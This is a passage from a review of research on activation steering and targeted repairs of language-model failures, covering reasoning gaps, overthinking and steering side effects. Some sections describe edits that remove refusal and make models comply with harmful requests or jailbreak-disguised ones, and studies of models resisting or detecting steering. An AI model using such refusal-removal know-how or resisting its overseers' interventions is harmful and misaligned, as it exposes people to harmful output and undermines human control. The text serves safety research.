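This is weaker evidence of unused skill than the steering experiment, in which the base model wrote every disputed token itself. Here a model more than ten times as large wrote the inserted tokens. Planning words made up a third of those that Shen and colleagues could classify, but the other two-thirds were numbers, operators and other parts of calculations. Some of these may have contained results the small model could not have worked out.

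### Finding the idea and carrying it out

On harder problems, a model may be able to carry out a solution but not find the idea behind it. In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately, using 182 maths problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. For each problem they wrote down the key idea, a short statement of why the problem can be solved. They then gave 12 models four tasks, and the table shows the success rates for four of the models.

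| Model | States the idea from the problem alone | Solves the problem | Extracts the idea from a full solution | Solves the problem when given the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 67.0 | 100.0 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 24.7 | 52.8 | 92.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.6 | 26.4 | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 7.1 | 13.2 | 48.9 | 32.4 |

Giving the models the idea raised the accuracy of all 12, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from hints about the answer, because GPT-5.4 drafted the ideas with access to the correct solutions before human experts reviewed them. In a stricter test on three models, GPT-5.4 saw only the problem. Its ideas then raised accuracy by 12 to 16 points, and its step-by-step plans by 3 to 10. The models' own ideas hardly helped, and lowered Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy by more than 11 points, so dividing the work into two stages does not explain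 the gains.

Xing and colleagues then asked which failures further training could fix. They took problems that three Qwen3.5 models had failed to solve and whose key idea the models had not stated. The failure was discovery-limited in 147 cases, where the model succeeded once it was given the idea, and capability-limited in another 147, where it still failed. They trained the models on 709 problems from doctoral qualifying exams, using either ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs or self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that is given the proof guides one that is not.

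| Type of failure | Repaired by fine-tuning | Repaired by self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-limited | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| Capability-limited | 6.8% | 8.2% |

Training repaired discovery-limited failures almost three times as often as other failures, as one would expect if the models already had most of the skills they needed. But a model that can solve a problem with a hint is also more likely to solve it on a second attempt without any training, so luck may account for some of the difference. Training also lowered the 9B model's overall accuracy, by 6 points with fine-tuning and 5 with self-distillation.

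A model may still find an idea that it failed to state in advance. Qwen3.6 27B solved some problems whose key idea it had failed to state beforehand. In these cases, the idea often appeared about a quarter of the way through its reasoning, after an attempt that didn't use it. The model needed room to reason, and providing that is also an additive fix.

### A result that arrives too late

Sometimes a model has two facts and can look up each one, but has too few layers left for the second lookup after finishing the first. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) collected questions of this kind where a model could answer each part separately but not the whole question.

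To find the layer at which the model represents "John Lennon", the researchers copied the activation at the last token of "Imagine" into another prompt, which makes the model describe whatever is at that position. If the model described Lennon, the activation already represented him. This usually happened in the early layers. Yoko Ono appeared later, in the middle and upper layers at the end of the original prompt.

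Suppose that "John Lennon" first appears at layer 12, but the model can look up Lennon's wife only in layer 8. Layer 8 has already run, so the model can't use the fact even though it is in the weights. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate result appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the whole question correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not. The other models support this less clearly, since the delay was smaller in three of them, and in two the result appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

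Biran and colleagues then recorded an activation at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. This produced the right answer in 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. They counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs, so a user could not expect the same success rate. The repair used nothing from outside the model, but it added computation. Thinking in words has a similar effect, because a name the model writes down re-enters the network at the bottom layer. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than inserting activations.

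Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced the failure in an eight-layer transformer trained on 40,000 artificial facts. The training data also contained two-step questions, but these drew on only 95% of the facts. The model learned all the single facts and eventually answered new two-step questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%. Its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5%.

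They trace this to what the upper layers had learned. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second, which they had never learned to do for the remaining 5%. They fixed this by running the same four layers twice, so that anything the layers can look up is available on both passes. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did. In tests on natural language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

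The same mechanism helps explain why models often cannot reason with facts that researchers have edited into them. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on facts such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new country, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the old country's. They answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51–54% when the same questions relied on the original facts.

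Shi found that in 62% of the cases from Qwen2.5 7B, the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person still produced an activation closer to the old country than to the new one. Fine-tuning had changed what the model wrote, but not what its later steps used as input. When Shi replaced the activation at a middle layer with the model's own activation for the new country, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could still look up a head of state, but it needed the right country as input, and deleting the old country would not have supplied that.

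### Nothing to attend to

Some tasks are hard because they depend on noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, along with a copy that had about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. It scored the answers by F1, which penalises both overlooking missing lines and wrongly reporting lines as missing. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on, averaged 71.2%. Newer models may well do better, but a simple program that compares the two texts line by line would get everything right.

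When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into the poems, three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding them. The same models scored between 30% and 74% at identifying deleted lines, so the length of the texts was not the main problem.

Attention is a likely explanation. A head gives the most weight to the positions that best match the current token. An inserted line has its own positions and its content stands out, but a deleted line leaves no position in the copy to attend to. To find the deletion, the model has to search the copy for each line of the original and recognize when a search fails. This is hard because attention weights add up to 1, so a head returns a mixture of other lines even when nothing matches. Later layers may be able to detect that the match was poor, so a transformer can do the task, but only indirectly.

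Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by marking each deletion with the words "missing line". Each cell shows the scores without and with the marker.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5, 87.4 | 91.4, 97.7 | 35.7, 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2, 50.4 | 45.0, 59.2 | 31.3, 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8, 60.7 | 58.7, 78.9 | 29.0, 46.8 |

A row of underscores also helped, though less. The marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is, so the model only has to copy the missing text from the original. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from attention itself. Either way, the fix adds a signal that the text lacked, and there is no component to remove.

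Thinking helped less than the marker did. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. That much text suggests the models may have been reconstructing the document to find what was missing.

### Too much checking

Reasoning models can also check too much, verifying a right answer several more times after reaching it. This is a failure of commission and a better target for subtraction. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such overthinking corresponds to activation patterns that researchers can steer.

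Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, computed a direction v for reflection as the usual difference of averages. It overlapped with the average activation during reasoning in general, so they removed the overlap, much as other researchers had separated needless refusals from justified ones. At selected layers they then took away part of whatever component along v was there:

h′ = h − (1 − α)(h·v)v

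With α at 0.7, this strictly subtractive fix removes 30% of the component. On MATH500, Qwen3 30B used 21.8% fewer thinking tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.1 points. On the 350 problems not used to find the direction, it used 23.4% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 points. The average reduction across three models and two benchmarks was 16.9%. Hu and colleagues chose 0.7 after seeing results on the tasks, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

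*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes a simpler method, which lowers the probability of 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of course. In models whose weights had been rounded to save memory, this shortened the reasoning while accuracy held steady or improved. Penalising random tokens had almost no effect.

It is less clear that excessive checking causes wrong answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports more unproductive self-reflection in incorrect solutions than in correct ones of similar length. But difficult problems could cause both the errors and the reflection. If so, suppressing the reflection would save time without correcting the errors.

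Some checks are also necessary. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), negative steering shortened the reasoning on easy questions while maintaining performance. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that, on the difficult AIME 2024 competition problems, turning down a latent for verification cut the number of checks per answer from 13 to 9 and the length from 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that inhibiting reflection lowered accuracy, and suggests that inhibition mainly works by strengthening a "stop" signal. If so, needless checking might come from a stop signal that is too weak rather than from too much reflection.

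Other methods try to remove only unnecessary checks. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reflections that only confirm earlier work tend to begin with a word the model had given a low probability. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low shortened the output and maintained performance, and useful reflections could still begin with other words. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) describes blocking words like "wait" when the model is already certain of its answer. This made a distilled 7B model's answers to AIME 2024 problems 28.7% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The removal worked because the software used a measure of certainty to decide when to apply it.

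## What else changes when something is subtracted?

Turning down reflection can cost a model a correct answer, and steering against toxicity can make it avoid mentioning a minority. Side effects like these are common, partly because features overlap. Suppose hostility has the direction v and bluntness the direction u, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.5. Projecting hostility out of the bluntness direction leaves

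u′ = u − (u·v)v = u − 0.5v

The squared length of u′ is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so removing hostility takes away a quarter of the squared length of bluntness. The share lost is the square of the cosine, so it is 64% for a cosine of 0.8 and 1% for 0.1.

The loss occurs even when there is no hostility to remove. A blunt but friendly text might have the activation h = 4u. Its component along v is 2 because u points partly along v, so projection lowers its bluntness from 4 to 3. Subtracting a fixed 3v lowers it to 2.5. It also pushes texts that are neither blunt nor hostile past neutral.

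A component can also do several jobs, like the attention heads in Whisper that produced invented sentences but also helped to transcribe real speech.

### How far the effects spread

Overlap explains only a small part of the measured side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B, each along directions for about 50 behaviours. Another model scored the answers for 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or terser.

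Side effects between two behaviours can depend on which one is steered, but the cosine between their directions is the same either way. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The best measure of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction, which developers use as a safety check, did not show that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

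The likely reason is that later layers transform the shifted activation before it reaches the output. Ong and colleagues estimated this transformation from ordinary, unsteered text. They used it to predict whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, and were right in 68–78% of the cases they had flagged as major side effects.

### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Two projected out a difference-of-averages direction, and one of these then restored the component to its average on the comparison texts. The other three added a multiple of a direction. They tried to reduce hallucination and social bias. They also tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, which is the opposite of a repair but does involve removing refusal.

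The projection methods worked best for harmful requests and bias, though the improvement on bias was less than 20%, perhaps because the models already did well there. No method did much to reduce hallucination in Gemma or Qwen, but two of the methods that add a vector improved Llama's accuracy by 50%.

To measure side effects, Siu and colleagues compared scores on the datasets they had not targeted:

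entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and for moral and political judgement. The highest values exceeded 10% in Llama and were around 5% in the other models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2%. In the worst case, a social behaviour became 76% worse.

Some of the changes were hard to foresee. Steering models not to contradict a passage in the prompt moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing one kind of social bias could increase another. Removing refusal even improved one behaviour, making Llama and Qwen less likely to change a person's opinion while rewording it.

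Siu and colleagues also divided the improvement in the target behaviour by the entanglement. The two projection methods scored between 4.5 and 9.4 on harmful requests, but only between −1.0 and 1.2 on hallucination, where a negative score means hallucination got worse. One would expect this difference if refusal has a removable cause and much hallucination comes from a missing signal. But the models could write only 64 tokens per answer, so the tests would have missed anything that appeared later.

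### A weakness that ordinary tests miss

The edit that Wang, Hu and colleagues used against needless refusals seemed to have few side effects. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) also tested this kind of edit on harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals. Each cell shows the percentage before and after the edit.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to disguised ones |
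|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43, 100 | 55, 54 | 97, 94 | 55, 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52, 87 | 62, 60 | 88, 93 | 60, 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64, 92 | 49, 51 | 95, 96 | 92, 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35, 55 | 29, 29 | 92, 96 | 60, 50 |

The edit weakened a related safety behaviour in every model, as the last column shows, but it would look successful from the first four columns alone. The other four steering methods had the same problem, even though their training examples included refusals of harmful requests. Scores in the last column fell by 5 to 30 percentage points across all five methods.

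Goyal and Daumé found that, in Qwen's activations, disguised harmful requests lay closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 0, and the signal is 6 for a plain harmful request and 2 for a disguised one. If an edit lowers both by 3, the model still refuses the plain request but no longer refuses the disguised one. Testing only plain requests would not reveal how much the edit had reduced the safety margin.

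They found a similar weakness when they steered models to rely on a passage in the prompt rather than their own memory. The models still answered correctly without a passage, but irrelevant passages misled them more often.

### Methods that work on one model

DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's prediction from the final one, had worked well on Llama 2 7B Chat. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models, using the best settings for each. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers started to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier prediction did little to separate them.

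Da Silva and colleagues tested two other methods on up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals, with a vector. The first method adds a function vector to the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. The second copies a whole activation from a prompt with examples. Da Silva and colleagues call this activation a task vector, but it is unrelated to the weight differences that Ilharco and colleagues negated.

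The next table shows how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that five worked examples produced, across all combinations of model and task.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Copied activation | 69% | 35% |

The failures of these two methods show how risky it is to generalise from a few models, as most steering papers do. Both methods add something, though, so it doesn't follow that subtraction fails too.

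Testing in only one language can also understate side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, mostly by making two Gemma 2 models mention chosen concepts. In the smaller model, adding a difference of averages lowered fluency by 0.26 on a two-point scale in English, but by an average of 0.58 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of the 13 methods compared across languages, answers also lost more of their relevance in the other languages than in English. Overall, no steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a carefully written prompt without also causing more side effects.

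### When examples point in different directions

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite effect on individual examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Every kind of vector they tested worked on average, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

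The best behaviours to steer were those whose examples agreed on a direction. For each pair of examples, the researchers took the difference d between the two activations and computed its cosine with the average difference v. Two small sets of differences show what this measures:

| Differences | Average v | Cosine of each difference with v |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

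In the second set, most of each difference lies outside v, so v represents neither example well. Among the 36 behaviours, those with higher cosines had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along v. Developers can check both the cosines and the overlap before steering.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer thesis on these experiments, also found that about 150 pairs were enough to produce a stable vector for most behaviours. Easily steered behaviours needed fewer. More data will therefore not make steering more reliable for a behaviour with inconsistent examples, because the average becomes stable without representing them any better.

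The vectors also depended on the wording of the examples. For the same behaviour, different prompt formats gave vectors with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.07, projecting one out removes only about 0.5% of the other's squared length, so the behaviour might survive the removal. Braun and colleagues tested only addition, on one older model, so their results don't show whether this happens.

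### Acting only when the fault is present

A conditional intervention leaves the model alone unless a signal suggests that the fault is present. The version that Siu and colleagues used compares the activation with a condition direction c and acts only if the cosine exceeds a threshold τ:

h′ = h − αv if cos(h, c) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise

Researchers compared conditional steering with two kinds of constant steering. The standard kind excluded any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests too much. The second kind dropped this safeguard, which made steering more effective on harmful requests and hallucination but often more than doubled the entanglement. Conditional steering, also without the safeguard, was just as effective as the second kind on harmful requests, with entanglement close to the standard level. For hallucination, it was generally the most effective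 of the three, with only slightly more entanglement than the standard kind.

The condition did badly on bias, probably because questions about bias resemble the ordinary requests that the researchers used to set the threshold. It did not always prevent serious damage in other cases either. When the researchers conditionally steered Llama against contradicting a passage, the model became more biased, did worse on moral questions and complied with more harmful requests.

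Another option is to condition the subtraction on the feature itself. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a variant that changes only activations with a positive component along the feature's direction. This spares texts with a negative component, but it would still act on the blunt, friendly text, whose component along hostility was 2. One method that Yang and colleagues tested adjusts its strength at every token according to the activation. It was among the most effective, but it still lowered the other measures by an average of 12% of their range in the larger Gemma model.

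A condition is only as reliable as the signal it depends on. The medical detector, for example, lost correct answers whenever it misclassified them as false. Disguised harmful requests would be a particular problem because, if their activations resemble those of harmless requests, an edit meant to act only on needless refusals will sometimes act on justified ones too.

### Noticing and resisting

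Stronger models might undo an intervention. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, argues that steering has to be strong enough that the model can't recover from it but weak enough to keep the output coherent, and that this range will shrink as models improve. In a small test, the author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into identifying a caracara, a type of falcon, as an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

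This is weak evidence about subtraction, because the test pushed the models towards a falsehood that their knowledge contradicted. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, which makes the facts harder to override. One reader replied that they had found no clear limit with a different steering method in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues found that copied activations worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters. Anthropic also changed the behavior of the much newer Claude Mythos Preview by turning down a latent.

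Models sometimes recover from steering while it is still being applied, but rarely. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models with latents unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Smaller models did so in under 1% of cases, and no model did so in 7,892 trials without steering. Telling Llama to get back on track if it went off-topic raised the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 31.7%, according to McKenzie and colleagues' summary of the work. Ablating 26 latents reduced these repeated attempts by 25%, so those latents contribute to the resistance.

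Off-topic text can prompt a model to start again, but subtraction may leave nothing visible to prompt this. Experiments on self-repair found that later layers can still compensate for a removal, but this happens within a single run and doesn't require the model to detect anything.

The evidence that models can detect steering is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the concepts that researchers had added to their activations, with almost no false alarms. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) notes that steering can make small models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so a "yes" when asked if they detect a thought is weak evidence that they do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found no evidence in its own tests that models' reports track interventions on their activations.

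A model can reliably detect steering without resisting it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training seven models to detect added vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms, but the trained models were consistently easier to steer than the originals.
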